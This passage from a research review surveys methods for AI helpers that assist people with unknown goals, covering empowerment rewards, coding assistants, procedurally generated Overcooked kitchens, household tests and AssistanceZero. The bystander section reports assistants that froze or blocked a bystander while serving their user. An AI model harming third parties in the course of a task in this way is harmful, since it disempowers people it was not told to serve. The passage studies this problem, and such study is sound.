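Simulating random futures becomes impractical in large environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore estimate empowerment from recorded experience. They use "effective empowerment", which measures how strongly the person's actions influence the future under the person's actual policy, without searching for the best one. The helper maximises

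Σ γᵗ I(person's action; later state | present state)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the action provides about the later state. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead.

The method trains two networks to match each present situation with the state that followed it, out of a batch of alternatives. One network sees the person's action and the other doesn't. The difference between their scores approximates, up to a constant,

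log [P(later state | present state, person's action) / P(later state | present state)]

and this becomes the helper's reward. Suppose both doors in the corridor are open and the leader is equally likely to go left or right. A step to the left raises the probability of the left room from one half to 1, which gives a reward of 1 bit. If both doors are shut, the leader stays in the corridor whichever way it steps, and the reward for influence over which room it enters is zero.

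Myers and colleagues also prove that, for far-sighted agents, the person's average reward is at least (e/β) × √(effective empowerment), where β measures how rational the person is. Raising empowerment therefore raises this lower limit. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly and that the person can eventually reach every state. The average is taken over all those goals, so a person with one particular goal may gain nothing.

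On the grid with movable blocks, Du and colleagues' older method learned faster than the new one when there were two blocks. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did clearly better, and the older one did worse than a helper that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then ran experiments in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner trained by imitation.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random helper |
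|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method outperformed a random helper by 21% to 40%. The other methods were weak baselines, since reward inference did not clearly beat random action in any of the three kitchens. The comparison also lacks a helper trained on the partner's actual reward, so it doesn't show how much performance the method loses by not seeing that reward.

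In one episode, the helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It did this because adding to the same pot made its partner's action matter more. A helper rewarded for finished soup might have filled the second pot first.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. They argue that a programmer exerts little influence while typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

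The training method, Empower, takes existing programs and cuts each at a random point. A language model estimates how likely the next stretch of text is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. The assistant learns by imitating these examples rather than by trial and error, and nobody has to rate its suggestions.

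Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with a second language model in place of the programmer. With one small assistant model, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

Eighteen people then used an assistant trained with Empower and an untrained one whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They didn't know which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. But the trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the untrained one about 333, so the averages imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. The trained assistant's suggestions were also about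 half as long. People may have liked being interrupted less, and a simpler rule that made suggestions shorter and rarer might have pleased them too. These measurements don't show whether people's programs worked.

The link to empowerment is also loose. The method uses the improbability of the text as a rough upper limit on the programmer's influence, but text can be improbable without affecting what the program does, as with an unusual variable name.

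### When the leader needs fewer options

A helper that provides options is most useful early on, when the leader could still want many things. A person surrounded by blocks benefits from an exit whatever their goal, whereas a helper that guesses the goal wrongly can do harm. Near the goal, keeping options open can hinder the leader, who may want something that reduces what can happen next, such as landing a spacecraft, walking into a dead end for an apple or finishing a program. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them.

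A longer horizon prevents some of these failures, as it did in the dead end, but it can't help when reaching the goal permanently closes off alternatives. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, so that a helper could clear the way while the goal is uncertain and then assist with the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest treating choice as a constraint instead of maximising it without limit.

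Experimenters found out which horizons and coefficients worked by checking whether the leader reached its apple or landed its craft. So even if the helper never sees the leader's reward, the experimenters used the leader's success to choose how the helper learns. A designer who didn't know what the leader wanted couldn't make this check.

### When a bystander loses options

Giving one person more options can take them from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this by adding a bystander whom the assistant has no reason to help. They compare the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode, under two assistants:

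disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The experiment used 400 generated layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each set of abilities. In each layout, one assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment and another learned to infer and serve the user's goal. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

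| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the published definition, any loss counts, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could produce a rate near 50%. The middling rates are therefore weak evidence of harm, but the goal-inference assistant's 96% is strong evidence. That assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant included a randomly moving bystander in its calculation of the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

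The assistant still harmed the bystander in some layouts. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. The bystander was worse off only compared with having a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

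One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. Someone also has to decide how much each person counts, and a plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another.

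Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a measure that limits such trades. They also object that empowerment in bits doesn't show whether people can achieve anything they might want. They start from C, the discounted probability that a person would achieve a given goal, and define the person's power as the logarithm of the sum of C² over all possible goals. Squaring makes reliable options count for more, so someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has none.

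For a group, the measure is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × person's power)

where a larger ξ gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit give 0.68. Raising the stronger person's power without limit would bring the second group only up to 1, so an assistant gains more by helping the weaker person.

The assistant needs a model of how each person would act under every goal they might have, but it doesn't need to know which goal they actually have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) derives algorithms for calculating a measure of this kind, including one based on multi-agent reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves tests at scale to a companion paper.

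## Tests in procedurally generated environments

A helper that does well in one layout can fail in another. Procedural generation can expose such failures, but what a test shows depends on which level features the generator varies.

### What each kind of variation tests

In a fixed version of the corridor with two doors, a routine such as "walk three cells left and pull the lever" looks like help, but the helper would do the same if the leader weren't there. Each feature that the generator varies makes some such routine fail and gives the helper something else to respond to:

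| What varies in training | What the helper must respond to | What it can still ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The leader and the layout |
| Positions of the levers | The layout | The leader, if the apple is always behind the red door |
| Position of the apple | The leader's movements | The layout |
| Both | The leader's movements and the layout | Differences between leaders |
| Both, and the leader's habits | How this particular leader behaves | Whatever the generator keeps constant |

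A helper can pass one of these tests and fail another. If only the apple's position varied in training, the helper may correctly infer that the leader wants the left door, then walk to where the left lever was in training. If only the levers moved, it will find the red door's lever wherever it is, even when the leader wants the blue door. How often the generator draws each goal also matters, because learning about a rare goal does little to raise the helper's average reward in training.

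### Kitchens built from five layouts

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the layout of the game Overcooked on a very large scale. Two cooks put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Neither cook leads and there is no hidden goal, so the results bear on helping only indirectly. They show whether an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar layout, which a helper must also do.

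Earlier methods mostly trained an agent with many partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues did the reverse and trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but in a huge variety of kitchens. They call this cross-environment cooperation. Their generator builds a kitchen in five steps:

1. It picks one of the five standard hand-made kitchens and removes everything except the walls and floor.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a delivery counter on walls that a cook can reach.
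3. It puts a second set of these objects on any walls that are still free.
4. It places the two cooks at random. In the two kitchens with a dividing wall, it puts one cook on each side.
5. It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, and rejects any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as in a test kitchen.

The second and fourth steps keep the kitchens solvable. Without them, some kitchens would have a pot nobody could reach, and the agents could learn nothing useful there. The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the program's top speed of 10 million steps per minute.

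Jha and colleagues gave the same number of training steps to three methods that use a single kitchen. Plain self-play pairs an agent with itself. Fictitious co-play trains a population of agents by self-play, then trains a new agent with all of them and with their earlier, less skilled versions. E3T, the strongest existing method for single kitchens, adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and trains a network to predict what the partner will do.

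Jha and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero in all of them. The researchers explain that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left and interact" instead of how to cook onions and deliver them. Practice with many partners didn't prevent this, because the pot was always in the same place during training.

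Cross-environment agents could cook in the new kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, they also did better than the other agents with partners they hadn't trained with, even though only the other agents had trained in those kitchens. Another 100 million steps of training in one standard kitchen improved their score in that kitchen but made them worse in the 100 new kitchens.

The walls in every test kitchen came from the same five layouts that the generator used in training. The agents coped with moved pots and counters, but the experiment didn't test them on unfamiliar floor plans.

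### Why new kitchens help with new partners

Surprisingly, an agent that has trained only with itself can do well with unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues studied this in a smaller game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so each pair trained through self-play develops its own convention for who goes to which square. If the red agent goes up in one pair and down in another, both agents go to the same square when the pairs swap partners.

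The cross-environment agents trained with random starting points and randomly placed green squares, and never on the fixed version. When they played the fixed version with partners they had not trained with, they scored 0.931 of the maximum, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. The difference equals arriving less than two steps late. A convention such as "red goes up" is useless when the squares are placed randomly, so the agents probably learned to look at where their partner was heading and take the other square.

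Cross-environment training works less well when a task has more solutions. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could succeed on either colour if they both chose the same one. When paired with strangers in the fixed version, the cross-environment agents' score fell to 0.40. Fictitious co-play scored 0.25 and plain self-play 0.08.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues) reports a similar weakness in a game with two goal squares, where both agents must stand on the same one. Cross-environment agents coped with new goal positions as long as they had a familiar partner. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied levels and varied partners. If the two squares are equally good, an agent can't work out from the layout which one a new partner will choose.

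Zhang and colleagues trained the better agents in two stages. They first trained six partners separately in generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then learned to work with all these partners in generated kitchens and to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on what the partner does. The partners had different habits even though they had all trained in varied kitchens. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

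When paired with partners they had not trained with, the new agents outscored cross-environment agents in the five standard kitchens and in 100 generated ones. They also adapted to their partner's skill. In one situation, an agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained and could be expected to add another. If the partner was poorly trained, the agent used its onion to complete the soup in the other pot, so that at least one soup would cook.

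Jha and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random partner actions to their varied kitchens, but the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the extra noise made learning harder and would require larger networks or longer training. The type of variety may also matter, because an agent can learn to predict a partner with consistent habits but not one that often acts at random.

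### Higher scores or better company

Jha and colleagues also tested their agents with 80 people, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. Each person played 200 steps with each type of agent. Teams with a cross-environment agent scored higher than teams with an agent trained by fictitious co-play, but lower than teams with an E3T agent, which had trained in the kitchen where it was tested.

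People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and collided with them less often than with any other type of agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person will also go along with the person's bad strategies, which lowers the score. The E3T agent is the better helper for someone who only wants soup, but a person who wants to cook in their own way may prefer a cross-environment agent.

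In the later study by Zhang and colleagues, 73 people played in the same two kitchens. Agents trained with varied kitchens and partners scored significantly higher than cross-environment agents and four other types, and people rated them the most adaptable. But the comparison didn't include E3T, which had scored best with people in the first study, so it doesn't show whether the new agents do as well as E3T.

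### Unfamiliar states or incompatible habits

Two agents can fail together because their conventions conflict, or because one leads the other into a situation it has never seen. Both failures produce a low score, but they need different remedies.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second cause with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and its number is always even for one animal and odd for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob can guess the animal correctly every time if he learns to check whether the number is even or odd. But if he trains with an Alice who always presses the same button, he sees only two bulbs light up and doesn't learn what the others mean. He then fails with a new Alice, even though they have no convention to agree on. When Gessler and colleagues trained a Bob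 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed perfectly with every partner.

They then tested how much of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from this. They trained ten agents by self-play, regularly recorded games between all possible pairs, and saved every tenth state. In further training, each agent still played only with itself but started its episodes from these saved states, so it could get used to the situations that strangers create without practising with them.

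| Kitchen | Own partner, ordinary training | Stranger, ordinary training | Own partner, saved states | Stranger, saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Agents already worked well with strangers in the first two kitchens. In the other three, the saved states greatly improved their scores with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states, and is unsuitable for testing coordination.

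The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with strangers shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained, so conflicting habits may still matter there. The strangers were also among the ten agents that had supplied the saved states, and a person could create situations that none of the ten had produced.

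This finding suggests another reason why varied kitchens help with new partners. An agent that has seen pots and onions in thousands of arrangements is less likely to be confused when a stranger leaves a plate on an odd counter. Such variety can also be created without a generator. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create virtual variants of an environment by blocking some of its states, which exposes agents to many kinds of imperfect partner. Their agents also coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people.

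### Kitchens with a secret recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which familiarity with the states isn't enough. There are several possible recipes, and only a cook standing near a display can see which one is wanted. In some kitchens the other cook has to prepare the dish, so the two roles resemble those of a leader and a helper, although both receive the same reward. The kitchens differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe:

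- In "grounded coordination" kitchens, it can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, but this reduces the reward.
- In "test-time protocol" kitchens, there is no such button. The cooks only learn whether a delivered dish was correct, and have to work out a code from this feedback.
- In "demo cook" kitchens, it can show what is wanted by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Agents trained by self-play invented codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. These codes worked well between training partners but failed with strangers, that is, agents they had not trained with. In the simpler button kitchen, agents scored an average of 154 with their training partners and −55 with strangers. Wrong deliveries reduce the score, so two strangers would have done better by delivering nothing. Starting from saved states raised the score with strangers only to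 −17.

Agents did best with saved states in the simpler demonstration kitchen, scoring 170 with their own partner and 112 with strangers. Any cook would interpret an ingredient in the pot in much the same way, so the agents have less need for a private code. In the other five kitchens, even the best of the four training methods averaged between 6 and 62 with strangers. One method, which randomly relabels the ingredients during training to discourage arbitrary codes, improved results in most kitchens but left a large gap between scores with partners and with strangers.

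### When the leader changes its mind

The recipe in a kitchen can change after each delivery. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests goals that change during a task, since a person may change their mind halfway through. It uses a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed blocks of three colours. Collecting a block of the goal colour gives both agents a reward, and collecting any other block gives them a penalty of 1. Only the leader knows the goal colour, which changes about once every 48 steps on average. New blocks keep appearing at random, so a helper can't memorise a route.

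The researchers trained a leader, froze its policy and then trained a helper alongside it with independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately. A correct block gives a reward of R and a wrong one gives −1. If the helper assigns probability p to a colour being correct, collecting a block of that colour has an expected reward of pR − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(R + 1). A helper that ignores the leader assigns each colour a probability of one third.

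| Reward for a correct block | Average value of a random block | Confidence needed | What the trained helper did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.67 | 20% | Collected every block in its path |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | Often collected the right colour, with some mistakes |
| 1 | −0.33 | 50% | Collected nothing |

In the first and last cases, the helper did what is best for an agent that knows nothing about the goal. If random collecting earns a reward, the helper learns to collect everything before it learns to watch the leader. If random collecting loses reward, the helper learns to do nothing, as the first helpers in the Minecraft building game did. The helper has no simple strategy that ignores the leader only when the gains and losses from random collecting cancel out.

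A simple programmed rule did much better than all three trained helpers. The rule is to go to the nearest block of the colour that the leader last collected. This makes sense because the goal colour usually stays the same for some time. Even if the reward for a correct block is only 1 and the leader collects nothing more, the helper should remain more than 50% confident that this colour is still the goal for about 43 steps.

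Most of these results come from a single training run. They also don't show that the changing goal caused the difficulty. The researchers varied how often the colour changed, from never to very often, and the reward hardly differed. In another experiment they told both agents the colour, so there was nothing to infer, and training still failed when the penalty for wrong blocks applied from the start, with a total reward of about −1. The reward rose to 32.8 when they introduced the penalty gradually, and to 48.8 when the agents also had to predict the goal colour.

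A helper may therefore need to learn the task before it can learn to follow a leader. In another test, the researchers trained a helper that could see the goal colour, then hid the colour from it. This helper did better than one trained from scratch.

### Unfamiliar apartments

Household simulations test helpers in unfamiliar homes without telling them the goal. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) describes an early two-stage test called Watch-And-Help. The helper first watches a simulated person complete a task, such as setting a table, and infers the goal. It then helps the person achieve the same goal as quickly as possible in an apartment it has never seen. A helper that copied the demonstrated movements would fail because the plates and the table are in different places.

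*NOPA* made this harder by removing the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while helping. Its training data come from five apartments, and its tests use two others. The tasks are of five types, with 661 possible goals. A helper that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, which means the person finished in a little under half the usual time.

The network that proposes goals in *NOPA* learned from recordings of the person working alone. When a helper moves objects, it can change the apartment in ways that never occurred in those recordings, creating the kind of unfamiliar states that caused trouble in Overcooked. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the network only the initial and current states, not the whole sequence between them.

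*MindZero* (2026) uses the same household test but trains a language model to infer the goal. The model reads what the person has done so far, lists several possible goals and gives each a probability qᵢ. It then receives this reward:

reward = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goal i) + log P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum is high if the model gives high probability to goals that are plausible and would explain the person's actions. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals. In the corridor with two equally likely doors, suppose the leader takes one step to the left, which has probability 0.8 if it wants the left door and 0.2 if it wants the right one. The reward is −0.92 (using natural logarithms) whether the model gives the left door 100% or 50%. The highest possible reward is −0.69, which the model gets by giving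 the left door 80%, the same probability that Bayes' rule produces.

The model can therefore learn to infer goals without being given the correct ones. In the household version, a much larger language model estimates how well each goal explains the actions. Reinforcement learning trains only the inference, and the programmed planner from *NOPA* decides how to help.

| Model that infers the goal | Speedup with a simulated person | Speedup with real people |
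|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small language model | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| The same model after *MindZero* training | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, a large commercial model | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The training made a small model about as useful as the large one. The real people were 12 students who each completed four tasks. The difference between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant. The speedup with the simulated person was only 5.2% without the entropy term, and 10.3% with a single hypothesis instead of several.

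This is weaker evidence for generalisation to new apartments than it first appears, because one of the two test apartments was also one of the five training apartments. The test tasks were also of the same four types as the training tasks. The comparison doesn't include a helper that knows the goal, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the model achieved.

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* shows that a household helper can be useful without identifying the person's goal. In its tests, a simulated person has to carry certain objects to a certain place, in environments that differ from those used in training. In one task, the person delivered 53% of the objects alone and 64% with a helper that followed hand-written rules. But only 15% of the objects that this helper delivered were ones the person wanted, compared with 24% for a helper that acted at random. The rule-based helper had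 a good general routine for carrying objects, which worked in new rooms almost regardless of the goal.

### Untested combinations

Varied levels are a good defence against memorised movements, and they make a stranger's behaviour less disruptive. They don't tell an agent which of several equally good conventions a stranger will follow, and they don't teach a helper to infer a goal if the goal never varies. The experiments combine new levels, goals and partners in different ways:

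| Experiment | Level in the test | Goal in the test | Partner in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (Overcooked) | New object positions, familiar walls | Always soup | New agents and people |
| Gessler and colleagues, secret recipes | Same kitchen as in training | Hidden, from a known list | New agents |
| *ColorGrid* | New block positions | Hidden and changing, three known colours | Leader from training |
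| *NOPA* | New apartments | Hidden, known types of task | Simulated person and real people |
| *MindZero* | One new apartment, one familiar | Hidden, known types of task | Simulated person and real people |

The household experiments come closest to combining a new level, a hidden goal and a new partner, but in both of them a programmed planner chooses the helper's actions. No experiment in the table tests all three at once with a helper that learned its actions from reward. None includes a type of goal that was absent from training either, such as watering the plants for a helper that has only set tables and filled dishwashers. *ColorGrid* is the only one in which the goal changes during a task, and its helpers never met an unfamiliar leader.

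Testing a helper on new levels, new partners and new types of goal separately wouldn't be enough to predict how it would perform when all three change. A helper learns the goal from its partner's behaviour, so a new partner can also make a familiar goal harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of familiar and new levels with familiar and new partners in their small game. Adding familiar and new types of goal would make eight combinations, enough to measure how much each change reduces a helper's performance and whether one change makes the effect of another worse.

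## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with people

By 2019, programs that trained by playing against copies of themselves had beaten human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that the same training produces poor partners for people. An opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only raise the agent's score above what it planned for, but a cooperative plan may fail if the partner makes a mistake.

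In their example, one option is worth 8 to both players if the partner replies correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose another is worth 4 whatever the partner does. If the partner replies correctly with probability p, the first option is worth 1 + 7p on average, which is more than 4 only when p is above about 43%. An agent that has trained only with itself acts as if p were 1, so even an excellent player can choose badly when its partner is a beginner.

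### Cooks that would not give way

Carroll and colleagues built the Overcooked kitchens that much of the later research uses. They recorded pairs of people cooking, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained networks to imitate the players. They used half of the recordings to train an imitation that an agent could practise with, and the other half to train a separate one that stood in for a person in the tests.

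Agents trained with copies of themselves, or in a population of other agents, scored far lower with the human stand-in than with their usual partners. They struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. An agent that had trained with the first imitation network did much better with the stand-in.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the others in two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned the other agents' odd habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do.

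An expert agent's habits can get in a person's way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agent used only the top one and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would only go round in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way, although the helper should be the one to adapt.

The imitation acted more randomly than a self-trained agent, so practising with it exposed the agent to more situations. This exposure, rather than the imitation's likeness to people, may explain why it helped. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population training and planning should also make agents robust to unfamiliar situations, and those agents failed too. Gessler and colleagues' later success with saved states makes the explanation more plausible, because their agents practised without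 any human recordings.

### Helpers trained for weaker players

Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes (2021) directly compared experts with helpers in *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments*. They changed the arcade game Space Invaders so that both players worked for a joint score and neither gained when the other lost a life. They trained one network to control both players and saved single players from it at four stages between novice and expert. They also trained two medium-skill players with unusual habits, one that tended to stay close to its partner and one that kept its distance.

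They then froze each player and trained a helper as its best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. The last column gives the range for helpers trained with one of the other partners.

| Partner | With its own copy | With the expert | With its own helper | With other partners' helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 878 | 694 | 1,701 | 1,254 to 1,587 |
| Medium skill | 1,134 | 963 | 2,434 | 1,836 to 2,294 |
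| Medium, stays close | 1,111 | 457 | 1,932 | 1,185 to 1,227 |
| Medium, keeps its distance | 1,141 | 711 | 2,375 | 1,405 to 1,670 |
| Skilled | 2,141 | 1,826 | 3,844 | 2,733 to 3,838 |

Every partner did worse with the expert than with a copy of itself. The expert had only played with the other half of its own network, so it probably relied on its partner moving the way that half did. Longer training alone doesn't explain the helpers' advantage, since a helper trained for only as many episodes as the medium-skill player still scored 2,148 with that player.

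Tylkin and colleagues call the helpers robust because even a helper trained with a different partner always beat a copy of the partner, though the margin varied widely. With the partner that stayed close, the helper trained for it raised the score by 74%, while the others raised it by only 7% to 10%. Differences in skill between the training partner and the actual partner mattered much less than differences in habits.

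People scored 704 with the medium-skill player, 545 with the expert, 1,083 with the briefly trained helper and 1,547 with the medium-skill player's helper. Only ten people took part, and Tylkin and colleagues give no margin of error, so the order of the results is more trustworthy than the size of the differences. The joint score also counts invaders shot by either player, so the helper may have made the person more effective, or it may have learned to do most of the shooting itself when its partner is mediocre.

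A person's habits can also reflect their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. None of its training partners had given it a reason to avoid onions.

Training with partners that follow deliberately different conventions can help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four types of agent. People averaged a score of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the type of agent trained this way led to a higher average, and the difference was barely significant.

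### Five partners in training and 625 in the test

A care robot would meet many people with different abilities and tastes. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds someone, washes an arm or lifts a weak arm into place. The simulated patient can help by moving its arm or head, but may have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement.

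Patients also differ in how they want the robot to touch them. Each has a preferred range of speed and force, and may dislike repeated poking. A speed or force inside the preferred range earns the full preference reward. Outside it, the reward is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2w²)

where x is the actual speed or force, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. For a patient who prefers 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.18 earns only 14% of the reward for speed. Preferences can account for up to half of the maximum total reward, so a robot that reaches the right spot in the wrong way does poorly.

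Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 patients for each task, each alongside its own robot, and then discarded the robots. They trained a new robot with the five patients that cared most about speed, a choice meant to make the test hard, and tested it with the other 625. The robot received considerably less reward with the unfamiliar patients, almost entirely because it did not satisfy their preferences.

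The robot had seen too few examples to learn how to act on the patients' preferences. Goal inference wasn't the main problem, because the set-up includes those preferences in the robot's observations. The gap shrank considerably when more patients took part in training, or when the researchers chose the training and test patients at random from the same population. The test is therefore better evidence of the harm from training with a narrow set of partners than of the limits of robots. Its patients were trained networks that shared the robot's reward, and no people took part.

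### Partners out of sight

In all the Overcooked kitchens above, the agent can always see its partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with a limited view, which lose sight of their partner as they both move around.

Their agent has a separate memory that predicts where the partner is and what it will do next and over a longer period. During training, the program compares these predictions with what the partner actually did. The location target also reflects what the agent could reasonably know. For example, a partner that disappeared five steps ago can be at most five steps from where the agent last saw it. After training, the agent has only its own observations and predictions.

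With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, this agent scored 249 in an open layout and 126 in a ring-shaped one. The best existing methods scored 166 and 77. The agent's lead was smaller but still clear in a third layout, and well within the margin of error in a fourth. Yang, Jeong and colleagues report that a test with people also supported the method.

Researchers usually rank agents by their scores with artificial partners, but *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that they rarely test whether the same ranking holds with people. In its planned study, 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. Comparing each person's results with their own solo score will prevent a few very good players from making one agent look better than another.

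### A house with a hidden plan

*AssistanceZero* tests its helper with an unfamiliar person and a goal the helper has never seen. In its Minecraft building game, the person sees the plan for a house as a transparent blueprint, but the helper can't see it. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the tests use houses that were not in the training set.

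The reward depends on the edit distance d, the smallest number of blocks that someone must place or break to turn the current structure into the planned house:

reward = d before the actions − d after them

A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whichever player places it. If later effects are ignored, the helper should place a block whenever it is more than 50% sure the block is correct, as in *ColorGrid* when rewards and penalties are equal. Some useful work needs little knowledge of the plan. For instance, the helper can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

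The helper chooses its actions with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero. In Go, the program knows the rules and can calculate what each move leads to. In the building game, the search must rely on the network's predictions of the person's next action and the hidden plan. Each round works as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the helper.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
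3. It works out the resulting structure and estimates the reward by averaging over the plans that the network considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not examined before, then uses the network's estimate of the future reward from there.
5. It passes the result back to update the estimated value of each action along the way.

In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest value of

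Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the action so far, π is the probability that the network's policy gives it, N is the total number of tries from this situation, n is the number of those tries that used this action, and c is a constant. With c = 1, π = 0.2 and N = 100, an untried action gets a bonus of 2, while one tried 19 times gets only 0.1. The search therefore explores promising actions first but doesn't keep repeating them if the results are poor. Training then adjusts the policy towards the actions the search tried most often.

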